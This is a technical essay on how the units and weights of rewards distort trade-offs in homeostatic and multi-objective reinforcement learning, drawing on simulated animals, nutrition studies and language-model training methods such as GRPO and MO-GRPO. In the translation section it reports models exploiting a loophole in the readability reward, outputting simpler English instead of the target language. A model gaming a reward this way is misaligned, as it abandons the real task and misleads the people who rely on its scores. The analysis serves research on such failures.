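As $g$ increases, the number of visits under SFELLA rises towards $1/c$, where $c$ is the penalty for a visit. Under MORE, the number peaks when $g$ is about 2.7 times $c$ and then falls, because a few visits already bring nearly all the value that the bounded curve allows. If $c$ is 0.09 + 0.018 = 0.108, the peak should be at $g = 0.29$, which is within the observed range. This match may be partly luck, since the actual penalty grows as food and drink run low.

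Multiplying the gold reward by 16 is the same as changing its unit. Under a bounded curve, a larger scale for an objective can therefore make the agent spend less time on it, which a designer would not expect from raising a weight. This effect applies to gains, but a variable whose value is minus its distance from a set point never exceeds zero, so it uses only the loss side of the curve.

### Levels, changes and totals

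SEBA (squared error based alignment) is the rule in the study that most resembles homeostatic regulation. It leaves the primary objective linear and gives the alignment objective a value of $-X^2$, where $X$ must be zero or negative. Smith and colleagues intended it for measures such as the distance of a temperature from its set point. With the original rewards, however, SEBA did no better than the plain sum.

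They traced the problem to the rewards, which measured changes in the number of violations instead of the number itself. Dropping a bottle brought −1 and picking it up brought +1, which breaks SEBA's assumption. Squaring then turns a repair into a penalty, so picking up a bottle scores −1 while leaving it on the ground scores 0. A regulating agent would go wrong in the same way if it received the change in a patient's fever. Curing a fever of 2 °C would score −4 and ignoring it would score 0. The remedy is to square the deviation itself, and then take the difference between steps if the agent needs a reward for each step, as Keramati and Gutkin do.

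SEBA's scores also support the $k^2$ rule, although the paper doesn't mention this. Under this rule, multiplying the alignment reward by 10 should affect squared penalties about as much as multiplying it by 100 affects linear ones. SEBA scored 6.32, 3.43, 10.88 and 27.62 in the four tasks with a factor of 10, and the plain sum scored 6.05, 3.95, 10.86 and 27.42 with a factor of 100.

A designer must also decide whether to curve each reward or the total. The main experiments curved Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow an action. In another experiment, reported only in the 2021 version, the team curved each reward as it arrived. With this change, SFELLA lost its advantage over TLO-A in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors.

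When an agent adds up deviations over time and applies a curved penalty to the total, the length of a time step becomes another scale. Suppose a patient's temperature is 1 °C too high for ten hours. With hourly readings, the deviations add up to 10, and an exponential penalty on the total is about 22,000. With half-hourly readings, they add up to 20, and the penalty is about 485 million. If the agent instead applies the penalty to each deviation before adding, the switch to half-hourly readings only doubles the result, from 17 to 34. Every other variable's penalty doubles too, so the trade-off between variables stays the same.

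### Agents with one learner per need

Another approach gives each variable its own learner instead of using a combined reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built such an agent for a simulated world with four resources. Each resource raises one internal level, and all the levels fall steadily over time. The agent has to keep each level near 5 by moving to places where the resource it needs is plentiful. The researchers compared this agent with a standard one that has a single network and a single drive covering all four needs.

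In the modular agent, each need has a separate network that predicts how much every possible move will reduce that need's drive in future. The agent adds up the four predictions for each move and usually takes the move with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a)$$

Here $Q_i(a)$ is learner $i$'s estimate for action $a$. Summing these estimates makes the result depend on units again. With the exponents in the study, each learner's drive is the squared deviation of its own variable, so a change of unit that multiplies the variable's readings by $k$ multiplies the learner's estimates by $k^2$, just as with a combined drive.

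The study could not have revealed this, because all four needs had the same set point, starting level and rate of depletion. It did show that the modular agent reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration, whereas the standard agent's performance depended on a carefully chosen exploration period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner explores while the others control the agent's movements.

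Halfway through training, they tested robustness by suddenly fixing one of the four levels at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the standard agent let them drift and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the drive function instead of the separate networks. The standard agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. With one variable stuck 15 units from its set point, the drive is at least 225, and correcting another variable's deviation from 1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.002. In the modular agent, the learner for that second variable receives a reward of 1 for the same correction. Separate drives therefore kept a stuck variable from shrinking the rewards for correcting the others, but a single agent with a plain sum of squared deviations would also have avoided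 this problem. Comparing that agent with the modular one would show how much the separate networks contribute.

A fuller, later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found that modular agents coped better with changing conditions and continued to regulate well as the number of needs grew, in simulations across a variety of environments. These properties are useful for an agent with many set points, but they don't show whether its variables have comparable scales. The evidence for modular agents, like that for SFELLA, still comes mainly from the teams that designed them.

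Models of human behaviour give another reason to think that separate learners need a common scale. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes people's movements with separate modules for following a path, avoiding obstacles and collecting targets. The researchers used people's behaviour to estimate the size of each module's reward and how strongly the module discounts the future. They also tested a version with equal rewards for every relevant module. Overall, the full model came closest to the human data, so the rewards' relative sizes seem to matter for predicting what people do.

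Designers of modular agents can set reward sizes in advance. The simulated animal in *Efficient Concept Formation in Large State Spaces* has a separate reward for each need, such as water, energy or protein. It measures each need from 0 (death) to 1 (full satisfaction), and the reward is the change in that number. This removes the units and puts all the rewards on one scale before learning begins. However, the designer still assumes that being halfway to death from thirst is as bad as being halfway to death from hunger.

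## How a mis-scaled variable comes to be neglected and how to detect it

A badly wrong scale can still cause harm when the agent uses curved penalties or separate learners, so a designer needs to know how neglect develops and how to detect it. An agent can neglect a variable even while correctly minimizing its drive.

### How neglect develops

Suppose a designer enters a temperature tolerance of 5 °C instead of the correct 0.5 °C, but gives glucose its correct tolerance of 1 mmol/L. For the patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a glucose of 3 mmol/L, the fever should make up 16 of a total drive of 20, or 80%. With the mistaken tolerance, it makes up 0.16 of 4.16, or 4%.

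An agent that learns by trial then has difficulty discovering that cooling helps at all. Cooling by 1 °C should reduce the drive by 12 but now reduces it by 0.12, and the reward also varies for unrelated reasons, such as exercise lowering the patient's glucose. If this noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the agent tries each of two actions $n$ times, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference of $\Delta$ to be twice that standard error, the agent needs

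$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trials of each action. With a noise level of 3, a single trial of each is enough to detect a difference of 12, but detecting a difference of 0.12 takes 5,000. Under squared penalties, overstating a tolerance by a factor of $k$ divides $\Delta$ by $k^2$ and therefore multiplies the number of trials by $k^4$. A separate learner for temperature would avoid the noise from glucose, but if the agent then adds up the learners' estimates, it still weighs 0.12 for cooling against 3.75 for eating.

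Even an agent that has learned the exact value of cooling may have no reason to cool, because every correction uses energy or time, and a reduction of 0.12 may not justify using either.

If the agent restores glucose to 5 mmol/L and leaves the fever alone, the total drive falls from 4.16 to 0.16, an apparent improvement of 96%. With the correct temperature tolerance, it would have fallen from 20 to 16, an improvement of only 20%. On a graph of the total drive during training, a designer would see a steep fall followed by a flat line near zero, just as they would if regulation had succeeded.

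### The hidden dead band

Suppose that removing a deviation $d$ completely costs the agent $c$, in the same units as the drive, and that the penalty for the deviation is $wd^2$. The correction is worthwhile only if $wd^2 > c$, which means

$$d > \sqrt{\frac{c}{w}}$$

The agent does not correct deviations smaller than $\sqrt{c/w}$, as if the designer had given the variable a dead band. If the weight is set from a tolerance $s$, so that $w = 1/s^2$, the edge of this hidden dead band is at $s\sqrt{c}$. Overstating the tolerance by a factor of $k$ therefore makes the band $k$ times as wide.

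If the penalty for curing the fever completely is 0.25, an agent with the correct tolerance of 0.5 °C acts whenever the temperature is more than 0.25 °C above the set point. With a tolerance of 5 °C, it acts only when the temperature is more than 2.5 °C above the set point, so it does nothing for the patient at 39 °C.

The zone still grows $k$-fold under any penalty that is an increasing function of $d/s$, because the correction becomes worthwhile at a fixed multiple of $s$. The same is true if the agent incurs the penalty at every time step. An uncorrected deviation that would last for $T$ steps then accumulates a penalty of $Twd^2$, which moves the edge of the zone in to $s\sqrt{c/T}$, but a tolerance that is ten times too large still moves the edge out tenfold.

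The zone can widen even faster when the penalty for acting depends on the size of the correction. If each degree of cooling adds a penalty of $p$, the agent stops cooling when a further small reduction would add as much penalty as it removes from the drive, at $d = p/(2w)$. This distance grows with $k^2$. With $p = 1$, the agent would stop 0.125 °C above the set point under the correct tolerance and 12.5 °C above under the mistaken one.

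A hidden dead band, unlike one a designer has chosen, also changes width with circumstances, because its width depends partly on what the agent gives up to make a correction. While the patient is hungry, cooling means postponing a meal worth 3.75. If cooling has no other drawback, the edge of the band lies 0.97 °C from the set point with the correct tolerance and 9.7 °C from it with the mistaken one. The agent may therefore regulate a variable fairly well in quiet periods but let it drift a long way when other needs compete.

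### Simulated animals that need two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, varied the weights of two regulated variables and measured the effect on each. They trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints to walk around a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplies a different nutrient. Each nutrient level has a set point of 0, and the animal dies if either level goes below −1 or above 1. Eating a ball raises the level of its nutrient by 0.1. Both levels fall by 0.00015 per time step, which lasts a twentieth of a second, so one ball offsets about 33 seconds of depletion.

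The reward at each step was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small costs for tilting the body and for using the motors. The researchers defined drive as

$$d = \frac{2w_{\text{red}}}{w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{red}}}\, s_{\text{red}}^2 + \frac{2w_{\text{blue}}}{w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{red}}}\, s_{\text{blue}}^2$$

where $s_{\text{red}}$ and $s_{\text{blue}}$ are the nutrient levels and the two fractions always add up to 2. They trained animals with blue-to-red weights of 1:1, 2:1, 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1. The table gives the resulting multipliers, along with the error in red's tolerance, relative to blue's, that would produce the same ratio.

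| Blue-to-red weight | Multiplier for blue | Multiplier for red | Equivalent error in red's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2:1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.4 times too large |
| 4:1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2 times too large |
| 8:1 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 2.8 times too large |
| 16:1 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 4 times too large |

With squared penalties, a fourfold unit error therefore produces the experiment's most extreme ratio. Confusing litres with US gallons, a factor of 3.8, would give about 14:1. Confusing mmol/L with mg/dL for glucose would give 324:1, far outside the range the experiment covered.

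For an animal with a shortage of 0.3 in both nutrients, eating a ball of either colour gives a reward of 5 when the weights are equal. When the weights are 16:1 in favour of blue, a blue ball gives 9.4 and a red one 0.6. An ordinary unit error would be slightly worse for red, because it would cut red's multiplier to 0.06 while leaving blue's at 1 and the movement penalties unchanged.

After training, Yoshida and colleagues averaged the squared deviation of each nutrient over 10,000 steps in the arena, with 100 evaluations per condition. The error in the red nutrient grew relative to the error in the blue one as the weights diverged. Training had converged in every condition, so a designer who checked only for convergence would have found nothing wrong.

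### Animals confined to one kind of food

The researchers then borrowed a test from nutritional biology to see how the trained animals would compromise when they could not satisfy both needs. They made all twenty balls identical, with red supplying between 20% and 80% of the nutrients, and let each animal forage for 8,000 steps (400 seconds). They ran the test 20 times on each food.

With equal weights, the animals ate close to the best available balance, with somewhat too much of one nutrient and too little of the other. As blue's weight increased relative to red's, they came closer to eating whatever amount gave them enough blue, regardless of how much red came with it. Their regulation of red weakened gradually and didn't stop suddenly at any ratio.

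The published curves probably understate the danger of neglecting a variable, because Yoshida and colleagues averaged only the runs in which the animal survived and left out conditions in which fewer than about half of the 20 animals did. A rough calculation shows why so many might die. Over the test's 8,000 steps, an animal loses 1.2 units of each nutrient. On a food that is 80% red, replacing the lost blue would take 60 balls and leave a red surplus of 3.6. A surplus of 1 is fatal, so an animal that started at the set points and kept blue on target would die after about 2,200 steps. On any food more than about 65% red, it would die before the end of the test.

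The result should also be compared with that of the equal-weight animals, which ate too much red on the reddest foods. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that these animals had learned to collect blue balls whenever they were short of blue, and kept doing so in the test even though blue balls there contained mostly red. So some apparent neglect of a variable in an unfamiliar setting may be a habit that no longer works.

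### Inferring weights from what animals eat

The test comes from the Geometric Framework, a method for studying how animals balance their diets. *The nature of nutrition* (Simpson and Raubenheimer, 2012) describes it as a graph with one axis for each nutrient. The intake target is the point for the best amounts to eat over a given period. An animal that eats only one food takes in nutrients in a fixed ratio, so each food is a straight line from the origin, called a nutritional rail. If the line misses the target, the animal has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of another, or both, and the point where it stops is its rule of compromise.

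Cheng, Simpson and Raubenheimer (2008), in *A geometry of regulatory scaling*, looked for a common way to describe these rules. They used data on insects, birds and mammals, including humans, confined to one of a few diets, to compare ways of measuring and scaling the distance from the target. Yoshida and colleagues explain that this work places balanced compromise and complete disregard at two ends of one spectrum. The animal minimizes a weighted distance from its target, and in the limit where the weight on one nutrient becomes infinite, it disregards the other.

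For example, suppose an animal needs 100 units each of protein and carbohydrate, and its only food has four units of carbohydrate for each unit of protein. If it eats $b$ units of protein, it also eats $4b$ of carbohydrate. Minimizing $w_P(b-100)^2 + w_C(4b-100)^2$ gives

$$b = 100 \cdot \frac{w_P + 4w_C}{w_P + 16w_C}$$

| Protein-to-carbohydrate weight | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
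| 1:1 | 29 | 118 |
| 4:1 | 40 | 160 |
| 16:1 | 63 | 250 |
| Carbohydrate ignored | 100 | 400 |

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse, measuring how much an animal eats and calculating the weights that would explain it. The answer is sensitive to small errors. If an animal's measured protein intake is 62.5 units, the implied ratio is 16:1, but if its true intake is 10% lower or higher, the ratio is 11:1 or 22:1. Morimoto (2023), in *Nutrigonometry IV*, points out that Cheng and colleagues' "regulatory scaling factor" relies on distances between average intakes and has no estimate of error.

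The inference also assumes that one weight per nutrient is enough. Simpson and Raubenheimer note that fitness may fall at different rates for an excess and a deficit of the same nutrient, and that nutrients can affect each other. If a surplus of carbohydrate does less harm than a shortage, an animal could overeat carbohydrate and appear to give it a low weight, even though it would respond strongly to a shortage.

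### When disregard is adaptive

An animal that tolerates a large deviation isn't necessarily making a mistake. Morimoto compared two locust species by measuring the angle between the food's line and the line from the stopping point to the intake target. The angle is 90° if the animal stops as close to the target as it can, and smaller if it eats past that point. On a food with five parts protein to one part carbohydrate, the angle was about 10° below 90° for the migratory locust, a specialist feeder, and 31° below for the desert locust, a generalist. Morimoto took the averages from a published graph but had to simulate the variation between individuals, so the comparison has no proper statistical test.

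Desert locusts also follow different rules depending on whether they live alone or in crowds. On an unbalanced food, solitary locusts stop eating close to the point nearest their target, while crowded ones eat more. This may be because crowded locusts travel further and are more likely to find a plant with the opposite imbalance, which would balance the surplus they have already eaten.

In *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition*, Senior, Charleston and colleagues (2015) explored this idea by simulating evolution in a population of 150 animals. Each animal inherited a tendency, from 0 to 1, to keep eating an unbalanced food instead of looking for another. Low values evolved when there was little competition for food. When there was one balanced food and two with opposite imbalances, intense competition led to values above 0.9, because an animal that left its food might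 not get access to another. But when the only alternative to the balanced food was severely unbalanced, competition pushed the average down to 0.06. When that alternative was only mildly unbalanced, high values still evolved under moderate to intense competition. In these simulations, persisting with a severely unbalanced food was advantageous only when another food could make up for it later.

For any variable that drifts, a robot's designer can therefore ask whether the agent could correct it later without losing too much. A delivery robot can reasonably let its job queue grow while it recharges, since it can catch up afterwards, but it can't undo the damage to an overheated motor.

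A weighting that once worked can also become harmful when the environment changes. *Nutritional ecology of obesity* describes evidence that humans regulate protein more strongly than energy from fat and carbohydrate, and so eat too much fat and carbohydrate when their food is low in protein. *The future of human malnutrition* describes the extra energy intake as a passive consequence of this strong regulation. If a person needed 300 kilocalories of protein a day and regulated nothing else, they would eat 2,000 kilocalories in total on a diet of 15% protein and 2,400 on a diet of 12.5% protein. The person would give protein and total energy the same relative importance on both diets, but only the second diet would reveal the disregard for total energy.

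An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a variable has too little weight or the body doesn't need it. Yoshida and colleagues also trained animals with equal weights whose bodies discarded any surplus red and never ran short of it. These animals ate in the same pattern as ones that ignored red, but red was harmless to them. An observer has to know what a deviation does to the body or, for a machine, what its designer intended before calling the behaviour neglect.

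### Targets that an agent cannot reach

Pihlakas, who designed the food-and-water environment for testing agents, warns that if a variable's range is badly defined, the system may ignore or damage that variable. It may also damage variables with correct ranges while pursuing a target it can't reach. A designer therefore has to choose a reasonable target for a variable as well as declare that it matters.

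In the second case, a mistake in one variable makes the agent neglect another. Suppose a robot works in a 35 °C warehouse, and its motor runs at 45 °C when working and cools to 35 °C when idle. The designer gives the motor a tolerance of 5 °C but mistakenly enters a set point of 20 °C. The squared penalty is then 25 when the robot works and 9 when it rests. Resting lowers the penalty by 16, so the robot won't start work until its queue is more than four tolerances too long. If the set point were 40 °C, the penalty would be 1 in both cases, and the motor's temperature would give the robot no reason to rest.

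An engineer who noticed the long queue might conclude that its tolerance was too large and tighten it. The robot would start working again, but the impossible target would remain and keep distorting every other trade-off.

### Measuring each variable separately

The most direct check is to record the fraction of time each variable spends outside its tolerance band. Yoshida and colleagues did something similar when they averaged red and blue separately, which revealed an error that a single total could have hidden. In *Integrative models of nutrient balancing*, Raubenheimer and Simpson (1997) similarly criticize foraging models that measure only energy as too simple to describe nutrition realistically.

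This check fails if it uses the same tolerance as the drive. If that tolerance is mistakenly set to 5 °C, the band runs from 32 to 42 °C, so a patient who stays at 39 °C all day counts as inside it. The monitoring band should come from another source, such as a physician who has not seen the agent's settings.

Even with a correct band, the share of time outside it cannot reveal neglect of a variable that nothing has disturbed. The humidity in a sealed storeroom may stay on target for months without the agent's help. This measure also counts an hour at 38 °C the same as an hour at 42 °C, so the record should include the largest deviation and the longest spell outside the band. It should also include failed runs, since an average over only the surviving runs leaves out the most serious cases. A variable can also spend a long time outside its band because the agent lacks the means to correct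 it, and changing the scale would not fix that.

### Changing the unit and training again

A designer can also change the unit of one variable in the drive formula, leave the rest of the formula unchanged, and retrain the agent. If the agent's behaviour changes, the trade-off between the variables depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the designer needs several runs with each unit. The agent's sensor inputs should stay in their original unit, because rescaling them could affect how well its network learns even if the drive is the same.

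Retraining takes a lot of computation, up to 150 million simulated steps for each condition in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment. A version that needs less computation is to take recorded situations and recalculate, in both units, how much each available action would reduce the drive, as in the example of the patient whose treatment changed with the thermometer's units.

An agent can pass this check and still neglect a variable, because the check detects only scales that nobody chose. If a tolerance of 5 °C is too wide and the designer converts it correctly to 9 °F, the agent will behave exactly as before and leave the same fevers untreated. To detect a badly chosen tolerance, the designer can make it several times smaller without changing the unit and see whether the variable's deviations shrink.

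### Removing a variable

If a variable affects the agent's decisions, removing it from the drive and retraining should change what the agent does. Yoshida and colleagues made a similar comparison when they plotted what the animals with unequal weights ate beside the ideal curve for an animal that ignores red completely. The closer the animals came to that curve, the less including red in the drive affected what they ate.

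If removing a variable from the regulated set changes the agent's behaviour, the variable had some influence, but perhaps far too little. Unchanged behaviour doesn't always mean that the variable was neglected. If a robot's motor and battery heat up together, the agent may keep resting to protect the battery after the designer removes the motor's temperature from the set. Removing a variable that matters only in emergencies may also make no difference in an ordinary week, so the test has to include conditions that push the variable out of its band.

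A quicker method is to hold one sensor reading at its set point without changing the trained agent. This tests whether the agent uses the reading, but not why. For instance, a robot might use its motor temperature to predict how long a delivery will take. It could then change its route when the reading is fixed, even though it does nothing to prevent overheating.

### Each variable's share of the drive

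Calculating what share of the drive each variable contributes takes no retraining:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i d_i^2}{\sum_j w_j d_j^2}$$

A share of 4% for a fever of 39 °C would alert most physicians. But an average share over weeks of operation is hard to interpret, because a small one can mean either that the variable has too little weight or that the agent is keeping it close to its set point.

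The hidden dead band makes this worse, because a badly neglected variable can still have an ordinary share of the drive. At the edge of the band, the penalty $wd^2$ equals the cost of correction $c$, whatever the weight $w$. If $c = 0.25$, an agent with the correct temperature tolerance lets a fever rise 0.25 °C above the set point before it acts, and an agent with a tolerance ten times too wide lets it rise 2.5 °C, but the penalty is 0.25 in both cases.

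A better version replaces the observed deviations with reference deviations that an expert judges equally bad. The designer then calculates the penalty for each. If a fever of 2 °C and a glucose shortage of 2 mmol/L are equally bad but have penalties of 0.16 and 4, the designer can tell before the agent runs that the scales differ by a factor of 25. This method depends on the expert being right. It also ignores the penalty for making corrections, so it can't predict how wide the hidden dead band will be.

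### Telling the causes apart

Several of these checks give the same result for different problems, but their combined results can usually distinguish the problems. The table shows the expected pattern if the monitoring band comes from an independent expert.

| Situation | Time outside the band | After removing the variable and retraining | After making its tolerance much smaller and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
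| The agent regulates it well | Little | Its deviations grow | Its deviations shrink slightly |
| Its tolerance is far too large | A lot | Hardly anything changes | Its deviations shrink clearly |
| Its set point is out of reach | A lot | Other variables improve | Other variables get worse |
| Nothing disturbs it | Little | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Another test, suggested by the nutritional experiments, is to force a trade-off and find where the agent changes its choice. In a simulation, the designer can hold the patient's glucose at 3 mmol/L and raise the temperature until the agent chooses to cool the patient before raising the glucose. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C, the agent switches at about 38 °C, but with a tolerance of 5 °C, it would not switch until the patient reached 84 °C. A physician can judge whether these switching points are reasonable without understanding weights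 or penalties.

If an agent has learned by trial, the designer should look for the switching point within the range of conditions the agent met in training. Outside that range, the agent's choices may reflect old habits, as seems to have happened with the animals that kept collecting blue balls full of red.

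## Whether automatic normalization prevents neglect

Checking for neglect is laborious, so an agent that could rescale its own variables while it learned would save designers a lot of effort. Most recent tests of this idea use language models trained on several rewards at once, such as accuracy and brevity. Few of these rewards have set points, but combining different scales poses the same difficulty.

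### How GRPO compares answers

Most of the experiments start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. A program then adds up the rewards for each answer and scores the total against the rest of the group:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

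Here $R_g$ is the total reward for answer $g$, $A_g$ is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's totals. For example, totals of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO adds the rewards before it divides, so the division can't balance one reward against another. *MO-GRPO* includes a theorem about the result. If the group is very large and the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

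$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

The theorem applies to the choice of units. If the squared penalties for temperature in °C and glucose in mmol/L are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Switching glucose to mg/dL multiplies the standard deviation of its penalty by 324, and temperature's correlation with the advantage falls to 0.003.

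MO-GRPO's remedy is to turn each reward into a z-score within the group and only then add them up:

$$A_g^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_{i,g} - \operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}$$

With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its unit or zero point. This normalization changes the agent's preferences, unlike PopArt, which only rescales what a network learns to predict.

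In a small simulation in the same paper, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards, whose random noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO learned all three. This shows that standardizing can stop a noisy reward from drowning out precise ones. But the simulation doesn't test a conflict between two needs, because the three rewards had almost the same average for any given option, so the same option was best for all of them.

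### A translation model that stopped translating

The translation experiments do involve a conflict. The researchers trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They then had GPT-4o mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Comparisons won |
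|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. One of Llama's "translations" into Japanese was just a simpler English sentence, yet it scored 0.99 for readability. The two rewards have similar ranges, so a designer comparing those ranges would not have noticed a problem. In the plotted training run, however, readability varied more between answers than accuracy did.

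The judge's verdicts are harder to interpret. The judge preferred Qwen's MO-GRPO translations 88.8% of the time although both training scores had barely changed, so its preference probably reflected something that neither reward measures. For two models, it also preferred the GRPO translations to the originals, even though the GRPO translations had lower accuracy scores.

Part of the problem was a loophole in the readability score. When the researchers trained Llama to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. After they added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the gap in comparisons won shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5. Standardizing had limited the damage from a badly designed reward, but most of the difference between the methods disappeared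 once the reward was fixed.

### Tool calls in the wrong format

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method to fix a different problem. When GRPO adds up rewards, it loses information about how an answer earned its total. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation). If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. GDPO standardizes each reward separately, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, which stops them from growing as the designer adds rewards.

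The team tested GDPO on models that learn to call external software tools. One reward, from 0 to 1, measured whether the output followed the required format, and the other, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct. The table gives averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74% | 17.88% |
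| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0% | 29.26% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

The 0% format score is the clearest case of neglect in these experiments. The model never learned the format, although its accuracy was close to the GRPO model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable.

A difference in scale may also have contributed, but only across groups. Dividing a group's totals by one number changes how much that group counts, but not the balance between format and correctness within it. Suppose four answers are equally correct and two of them follow the format. GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1, which would be 0.5 and −0.5 without the division. In another group, all the answers follow the format, but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3. GRPO again gives 1 and −1, but without the division the advantages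 would be 3 and −3, so differences in format would count a sixth as much as differences in correctness. Plain GRPO therefore already does some automatic normalization, and separate standardization added a smaller improvement. In a model twice the size, that improvement was only 0.59 percentage points for format and 1.67 for accuracy.

### When the spread is only noise

Dividing by a standard deviation gives every reward the same spread, even one whose variation is meaningless. Suppose eight sampled plans for the patient leave temperature readings between 37.00 and 37.02 °C, and the differences are thermometer noise. After standardizing, these differences count as much as a spread from 37 to 41 °C would. The agent then receives an uninformative temperature signal that competes at full strength with a real signal about glucose.

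*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in language-model agents that take several steps to finish a task. The agents had a single total reward, so the experiments don't test separate standardization, but they show how little an agent learns from prompts where rewards hardly vary. On those prompts, the reward contributed little to each update, and most of the update came from terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its answers varied. In a box-pushing puzzle, an agent trained only on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for an agent trained only on the quarter with the least varied rewards.

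One proposed remedy is to skip prompts whose rewards hardly vary. With a standard training algorithm, this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But in a navigation task with slippery ground, filtering lowered GRPO's success rate by 3 percentage points. The filter's advantage also disappeared when movements were almost entirely random, because rewards then varied a lot for reasons outside the agent's control.

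A designer with several regulated variables could filter each one separately, but would have to decide how much variation is too little. Choosing a cut-off of 0.1 °C means judging that smaller temperature differences don't matter, which is close to stating a tolerance. If the designer applied one filter to the total instead, the choice of units would matter again, because the variable with the largest numbers would determine which situations the agent learns from.

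### Frozen scales and forced equality

In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Alibaba's developers froze the reward scales to stop them drifting. They set the scales using statistics from the starting model's answers to a set of medical questions. They also limited each standardized reward to a fixed range to remove extreme values.

MO-GRPO tests frozen scales more directly. The researchers estimated the mean and variance of both translation rewards on data from 2021 and kept them fixed. The model trained this way didn't sacrifice accuracy for readability, and it did almost as well as one trained with rewards standardized within each group. The researchers concluded that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But the statistics differed between kinds of text, and they warn that this can make learning unstable.

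The Alibaba team also tried to guarantee that no reward was neglected. After every step, their program measured each reward's share of the weighted total and adjusted the weights to make the shares equal. The result was worse than neglecting a single reward. Formatting is easier to learn than medical reasoning, so its score rose quickly and the program cut its weight. The model then stopped formatting correctly, the program raised the weight again, and the cycle repeated. Several scores swung up and down, and between steps 200 and 400 the model largely stopped using image search.

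An alternative scheme gave each reward a target score $T_k$ and multiplied its weight by

$$\exp\left(\alpha \max(0,\; T_k - \bar s_k)\right)$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the current average score and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weight responds. This is close to regulation around a set point with a one-sided dead band. A large shortfall raises the weight, and once the score reaches its target the extra weight disappears. Two further factors raised the weight of rewards on which the model was doing badly and lowered the weight of rewards that overlapped. When senior physicians reviewed answers to 100 hard questions, they found 9 severe errors with this scheme and 21 with equal shares. Both schemes started from frozen scales, so the comparison shows that a common scale is not enough to keep several objectives in balance. It doesn't show how much freezing helped.

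### Skewed and overlapping rewards

A z-score is a poor summary of a reward that almost always takes the same value. Suppose 15 of 16 answers stay within a length limit and earn 1, and the other earns 0. The failing answer gets a z-score of −3.87 and each of the others gets 0.26, so the failing answer carries half of the total signal about length.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, replace z-scores with a method based on order. They sort the rewards in a group and measure the gap between each neighbouring pair as

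$$\log\left(1 + \frac{|r_{j+1} - r_j|}{\beta\, \sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the width of the middle half of that reward's values across the whole batch, and $\beta$ controls the compression. The answers are then spread along a bell curve in proportion to these gaps. Units still cancel, because the gap and $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ change together, while the logarithm stops one extreme answer from dominating.

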